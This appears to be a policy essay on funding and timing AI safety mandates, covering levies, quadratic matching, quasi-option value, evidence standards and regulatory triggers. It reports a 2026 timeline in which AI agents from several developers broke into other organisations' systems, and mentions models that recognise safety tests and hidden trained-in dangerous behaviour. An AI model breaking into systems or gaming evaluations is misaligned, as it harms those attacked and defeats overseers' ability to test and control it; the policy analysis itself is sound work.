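Companies may spend less of their own money when public funding is available. Varian's model gives an extreme case, in which each party's effort is a perfect substitute for the others'. Suppose Alder would otherwise spend $10 million on tests for embarrassing chatbot answers. If the government pays for $4 million of the same work, Alder cuts its own spending to $6 million and no extra testing is done.

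Governments can fund safety research that companies would not do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which kinds of safety research companies have an incentive to pursue. It suggests that funders also ask whether a project might cause harm and who is best placed to carry out the work. Universities, for example, may be well suited to studying how models work internally.

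Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments to support only the alignment research (work that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend) that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. This concern is serious for broad alignment grants, but much weaker for disease surveillance or secure test facilities, which do little to improve anyone's model.

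Governments can sometimes require companies to provide a public good instead of funding it themselves. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* proposes that each developer release a small model trained to imitate its large one, so that outsiders can do safety research on it. The developer would pay for one extra training run. The research would help only if findings from the small model also held for the large one. The paper also lists faster innovation as a benefit, but anyone who fears that capabilities are advancing too quickly would see it as a drawback.

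### Making developers pay

Taxpayers may reasonably object to funding research that makes rich companies' products safer. Under the British plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute, giving the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million from the government. The credits are voluntary, probably cost the developers less than their face value, and cover access to models rather than independent staff.

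A levy would be more dependable. If five developers each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.6% would raise the $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A flat levy would not reward careful developers, but it could fund the staff who check how careful each developer is. Congress should set the rate and leave the spending to the agency, so that developers cannot cut the budget of an evaluator they dislike.

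Guarantee premiums are another possible source of funding. Trout proposes using revenue from his state insurance programme to match what developers spend on safety research. The match would use quadratic financing, which favours research that several developers find useful. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets (√4)², or $4 million, so the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, and the government adds $12 million.

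The method also rewards cheating. A developer could secretly split its $4 million among three partners and itself to collect the extra $12 million, or rivals could agree to back each other's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges that the method needs defences against both. Collusion would be a particular risk in an industry with only a handful of contributors. Developers would also choose research that lowered their premiums, so independent grants would still have to cover any dangers that the premiums did not reflect.

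*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a law requiring developers to join a mutual insurer would in effect make them fund safety research together, and none could benefit without contributing.

None of these sources can pay for the first evaluators. A levy needs legislation, and premiums need a guarantee or a mutual that does not yet exist. Taxpayers would have to advance the money, which a later levy could repay.

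## When should a government move from one measure to the next?

A government that hires evaluators too early wastes some money on salaries. Imposing a testing duty too early costs more and is harder to undo, because repeal takes another vote and companies cannot recover their compliance spending. Imposing it too late may allow a disaster that nobody can reverse.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice, whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows what it is worth. Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million but would permanently flood a valley that is equally likely to turn out to be worth $40 million or $140 million. The valley is worth $90 million on average, so judged by the averages, the government should build the dam. But if the government waits until it knows the valley's value,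 it can build if the valley is worth $40 million and preserve it if it is worth $140 million. Waiting therefore yields $120 million on average, $20 million more than building now. That difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Opponents of an early mandate can argue that the law would be hard to reverse, and supporters can say the same of a catastrophe. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers both kinds of irreversibility together. A power station cannot recover the money it spends on pollution filters, which favours waiting, but damage to a lake can also be permanent, which favours acting early.

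In Pindyck's model, each ton of a pollutant does damage worth θ dollars a year, and θ moves up and down at random. Society can pay a fixed sum to end emissions permanently. If θ never changed, the government should act as soon as the benefits covered the cost. Because θ does change, the government should wait until it is higher by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If θ has no upward or downward trend, γ is the positive solution of

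½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r

where σ measures how much θ fluctuates and r is the interest rate.

In Pindyck's example, ending emissions costs $2 billion, r is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour acting once θ reached $16. If σ is 0.2, γ is 2 and the threshold doubles to $32. If σ is 0.4, the threshold rises to almost $60. If the pollutant never disappeared, the $32 threshold would fall to about $21, because delay would do more lasting damage.

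In Pindyck's model, more uncertainty always means more delay, but only because damage builds up gradually. Waiting another month adds one month of emissions, whereas a month without a safeguard on a frontier model could cause the entire loss. Pindyck also assumes that society can never recover any of the policy's cost, and accepts that this may be extreme. A testing duty is easier to reverse, since developers stop paying for tests once the duty ends.

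The right time to move also depends on how quickly people learn about the risk. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting on climate policy can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points could arrive quickly. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because models improve within months and heavy tails make the chance of a catastrophe very slow to learn.

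*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information would arrive with time whatever the government decided. Much of the important information about AI does not arrive that way, because officials learn what a model can do by testing it. If no law gives them access, they may know little more after five years, in which case waiting has little or no quasi-option value.

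### Too early to know, too late to control

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The internet is an example. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers were calling for better security by 1976, when the network served a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses became entrenched as the internet turned commercial.

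Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite it often neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For AI, a government could require hospitals and banks to be able to switch models quickly. Officials would then find it easier to suspend a dangerous model, because these essential services would not depend on it.

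Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have often escaped the dilemma. They controlled some risks of new technologies because they already understood how the harm occurred, as with most pollution from burning fuel. They controlled others, such as nuclear accidents, because a few competent organisations ran every site. Governments have struggled more with newly discovered causes of harm and with technologies that anyone can adapt to many uses.

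A rule against helping novices make pathogens is feasible now because doctors understand epidemics and only a few companies build the leading frontier AI models. The rule will become harder to enforce once anyone can download comparable models. Officials know less about what to require for loss of control, because it is a new cause of harm.

### What a five-year delay costs

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a mandate would halve that chance. The mandate would then prevent an expected loss of $25 billion a year. If the government first spends five years on lighter measures that achieve nothing, the delay adds about $125 billion to the expected loss. The delay is worthwhile only if the mandate would cost more than $25 billion a year. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% a year, that threshold falls to $0.25 billion a year.

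The realistic cost could easily lie between those two figures. If a mandate delayed 20 models a year by two months each, and each delay cost $400 million, the total would be $8 billion a year. At that cost, the government should impose the mandate immediately if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.32%, and can try lighter measures first if it is lower.

So far we have assumed that the mandate is certain to work, but it might achieve nothing, perhaps because models recognise the tests. The table shows the expected net gain over 20 years if the chance of such a failure is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and the mandate costs $8 billion a year.

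| Choice | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Impose the mandate now and keep it | $90bn |
| Wait five years, learn whether it would work, and impose it only if so | $128bn |
| Wait five years, learn nothing, and impose it anyway | $68bn |
| Impose it now and repeal it after five years if it has proved useless | $150bn |

Waiting is better than a permanent mandate in this example, but only if the government learns something while it waits. If the chance that the mandate is useless were below about 35%, even a permanent mandate would be better than waiting. The best option is a mandate that the government can drop.

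Five years without a major incident would not show whether the mandate works, because such a period is about 95% likely with no mandate and 97.5% likely with one that works. Officials would need more direct evidence, such as whether evaluators can find dangerous behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### How much evidence is enough?

No existing data can show whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 0.32%. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. California's governor gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's current law.

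Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. Developers decide what to publish, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to keep written records of dangers, because a court might later see them. Past success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed during a launch.

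Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register models or report incidents is a process rule. Not knowing enough about the risks may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because the reports would provide evidence. The researchers list 15 process measures that would produce evidence. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute.

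Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report of June 2025, which accepts simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, because people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also describes how oil companies' own models forecast global warming fairly accurately while the companies stressed the uncertainty in public. The report recommends disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, much as Casper and colleagues do.

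The two sides therefore largely agree about gathering information first. They differ more over calls for further evidence. Casper and colleagues compare these calls to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

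Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is meaningless without past data. They are right that there are no past data to calibrate such estimates, but a government that insisted on having them could never act before the first catastrophe.

It makes more sense to require stronger evidence for measures that would do more harm if they turned out to be mistaken. A reporting duty costs little, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. An order to withhold a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so officials should issue one only after they have test results for that model or the developer has refused to allow tests. Outside audits require an intermediate level of evidence because, although they are process rules, they take up the time of scarce experts.

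### Choosing a trigger

By setting a trigger, a government fixes the standard of evidence in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compares capability thresholds to tripwires. Officials need to decide what will happen when a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but they do not have to predict when that will be.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a threshold by how early and how well it can be measured, and by whether outsiders can check the result. The table applies these tests to four possible triggers.

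| Trigger | How early it works | How measurable it is | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Before release | Fairly well for narrow skills, poorly for loss of control | Choose easy tests, or rely on models that recognise them |
| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Well, if somebody reports it | Hide the incident or play it down |
| Broken commitment | Often before any harm | Well, but only if the promise was specific | Promise little, or rewrite the promise |
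| Insurers' withdrawal | Before or after harm | Well, from filings and policy terms | Insure itself through a subsidiary |

Of the four, only capability thresholds are designed to work before release, and developers already use them. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, set below the level the company considered critical. The gap between the two levels gives people time to prepare, and a law could include a similar one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that developers' triggers are clear but apply only inside each company. To ensure that developers gain nothing by testing badly, a law could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the stricter measure applies unless outside testers can show that the model is below the threshold.

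An incident is more concrete than a test result, but a company that reports one may bring stricter rules on itself. Even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines, there is some evidence that few people comply. In American aviation, NASA reduces this problem by collecting confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. An AI regulator could keep reports of near misses confidential, and base the trigger for stricter rules on events that someone outside the company can confirm, such as a break-in that the victim has detected.

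Broken commitments would be a good trigger for mandatory rules if the commitments were precise. But this trigger would give companies another reason to keep their commitments vague. It would work better if the government wrote the commitments itself, with dates and required evidence, and invited companies to sign them.

Insurers might withdraw because a risk has grown, because they don't understand it, or because they hope the state will take it over. Their withdrawal is better evidence that victims may go unpaid than that a particular model is dangerous, so it would be a better trigger for a backstop than for a testing duty. A trigger based on filed exclusions would already have been met, because insurers had filed more than 2,000 for AI by mid-2026, although few were using them.

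Computing power is a poor trigger for strict measures because it is a weak predictor of how people will use a model. But a developer can estimate it before training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as an initial filter for deciding which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act adds other criteria, such as whether a model has 10,000 registered business users, and lets a scientific panel alert the regulator to dangerous models that the numerical thresholds miss.

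Using several triggers can make evasion harder, but it also changes the number of false alarms. Suppose each of three independent triggers catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If any one trigger is enough for the government to act, it catches 94% of dangerous models but flags 27% of safe ones. If all three are required, it flags almost no safe models but catches only 22% of dangerous ones. A single trigger should therefore be enough for a minor step, such as an extra test. A long suspension needs stronger evidence, but setting the bar too high would let the most dangerous models through.

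### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a measure before it is needed and have it take effect when the trigger is met. For example, a law could require outside testing of every frontier model from 30 days after government evaluators find that any model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. Developers could keep to voluntary testing until then, but they would know what would replace it. By contrast, European carmakers made their emissions promise under the threat of a law that nobody had yet written, and the law came 11 years later.

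The regulator still has to exist, and have staff who can recognise the trigger, before the trigger is met. Officials might also refuse to confirm an embarrassing finding, so the law could have the measure take effect automatically after a deadline unless they publish reasons for blocking it. The law should also let the regulator update the tests, because a threshold based on a 2026 test could soon become meaningless.

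Conditional laws work badly if the trigger is the disaster they are meant to prevent. If a law required testing only after an AI-assisted epidemic, the government would save time on drafting, but the testing would start too late to help that epidemic's victims. For the worst risks, the trigger has to be a dangerous capability or a near miss.

A sunset clause works in the other direction by ending a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Parson argues that governments that regulate before they understand a risk must be able to tighten or loosen the rules later. Similarly, biologists in the 1970s paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and then resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules.

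Such a clause makes the fourth choice in the earlier table possible, but it can also end a mandate that works. Legislators may take five years without a serious incident as proof that the danger was exaggerated, or they may be deadlocked when the mandate is due to expire. Congress has repeatedly renewed the terrorism insurance guarantee, which organised businesses wanted. An AI safety rule may lack such support, because the people it protects do not know that they would otherwise have been harmed, while the companies that pay for it know the cost. It would be safer to require a review and keep the mandate unless the review finds that it does not work.

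### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to stricter rules?

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and no federal law prescribed a response. The year is therefore a test of whether incidents lead to stricter rules when nobody has agreed on a trigger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* covers the bills members of Congress announced in early September and the statements of 12 to 14 September, and links the summer's bills to the attack on Hugging Face.

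| Date in 2026 | What developers disclosed or said | What American officials did |
|---|---|---|
| June | | The administration restricted the release of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| July | OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during the summer | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and a bill to require shutdown controls |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access, and Meta disclosed a similar one | Members of Congress announced bills to ban superintelligence and to control AI agents |
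| 12 to 14 September | The heads of four leading developers called for slower development | The House Speaker said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House Accord | The president promised not to limit the technology |
| 19 November to 3 December | | A House member summarised a revised FRONTIER Act, and a senator introduced a bill to require approval before release |

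Lawmakers responded to the incidents with bills within weeks, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. The administration's main completed response was a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on models that enter systems in unintended ways to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Officials therefore asked companies to improve their own controls after those controls had failed.

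The year's strictest action, the June restrictions that ARI described, came before the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, so those disclosures did not prompt it.

A more favourable interpretation is that the known damage was small and five months is a short time for Congress, especially when an election takes up part of it. A president who opposed regulation also made a binding response less likely, so another government might have reacted differently. A much larger disaster might have produced a law within days. But for catastrophic risks, small incidents may be the only warnings that come early enough to be useful.

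The details of a trigger would have mattered a great deal in 2026. A trigger requiring $100 million of damage would probably not have been met, because none of the disclosed break-ins is known to have cost that much. If Congress had passed a testing duty in 2025 that took effect after any confirmed break-in by an AI model, the duty would have applied by the end of August 2026. Developers might have complained that the trigger was too sensitive, but Congress would not have needed to draft a bill first.
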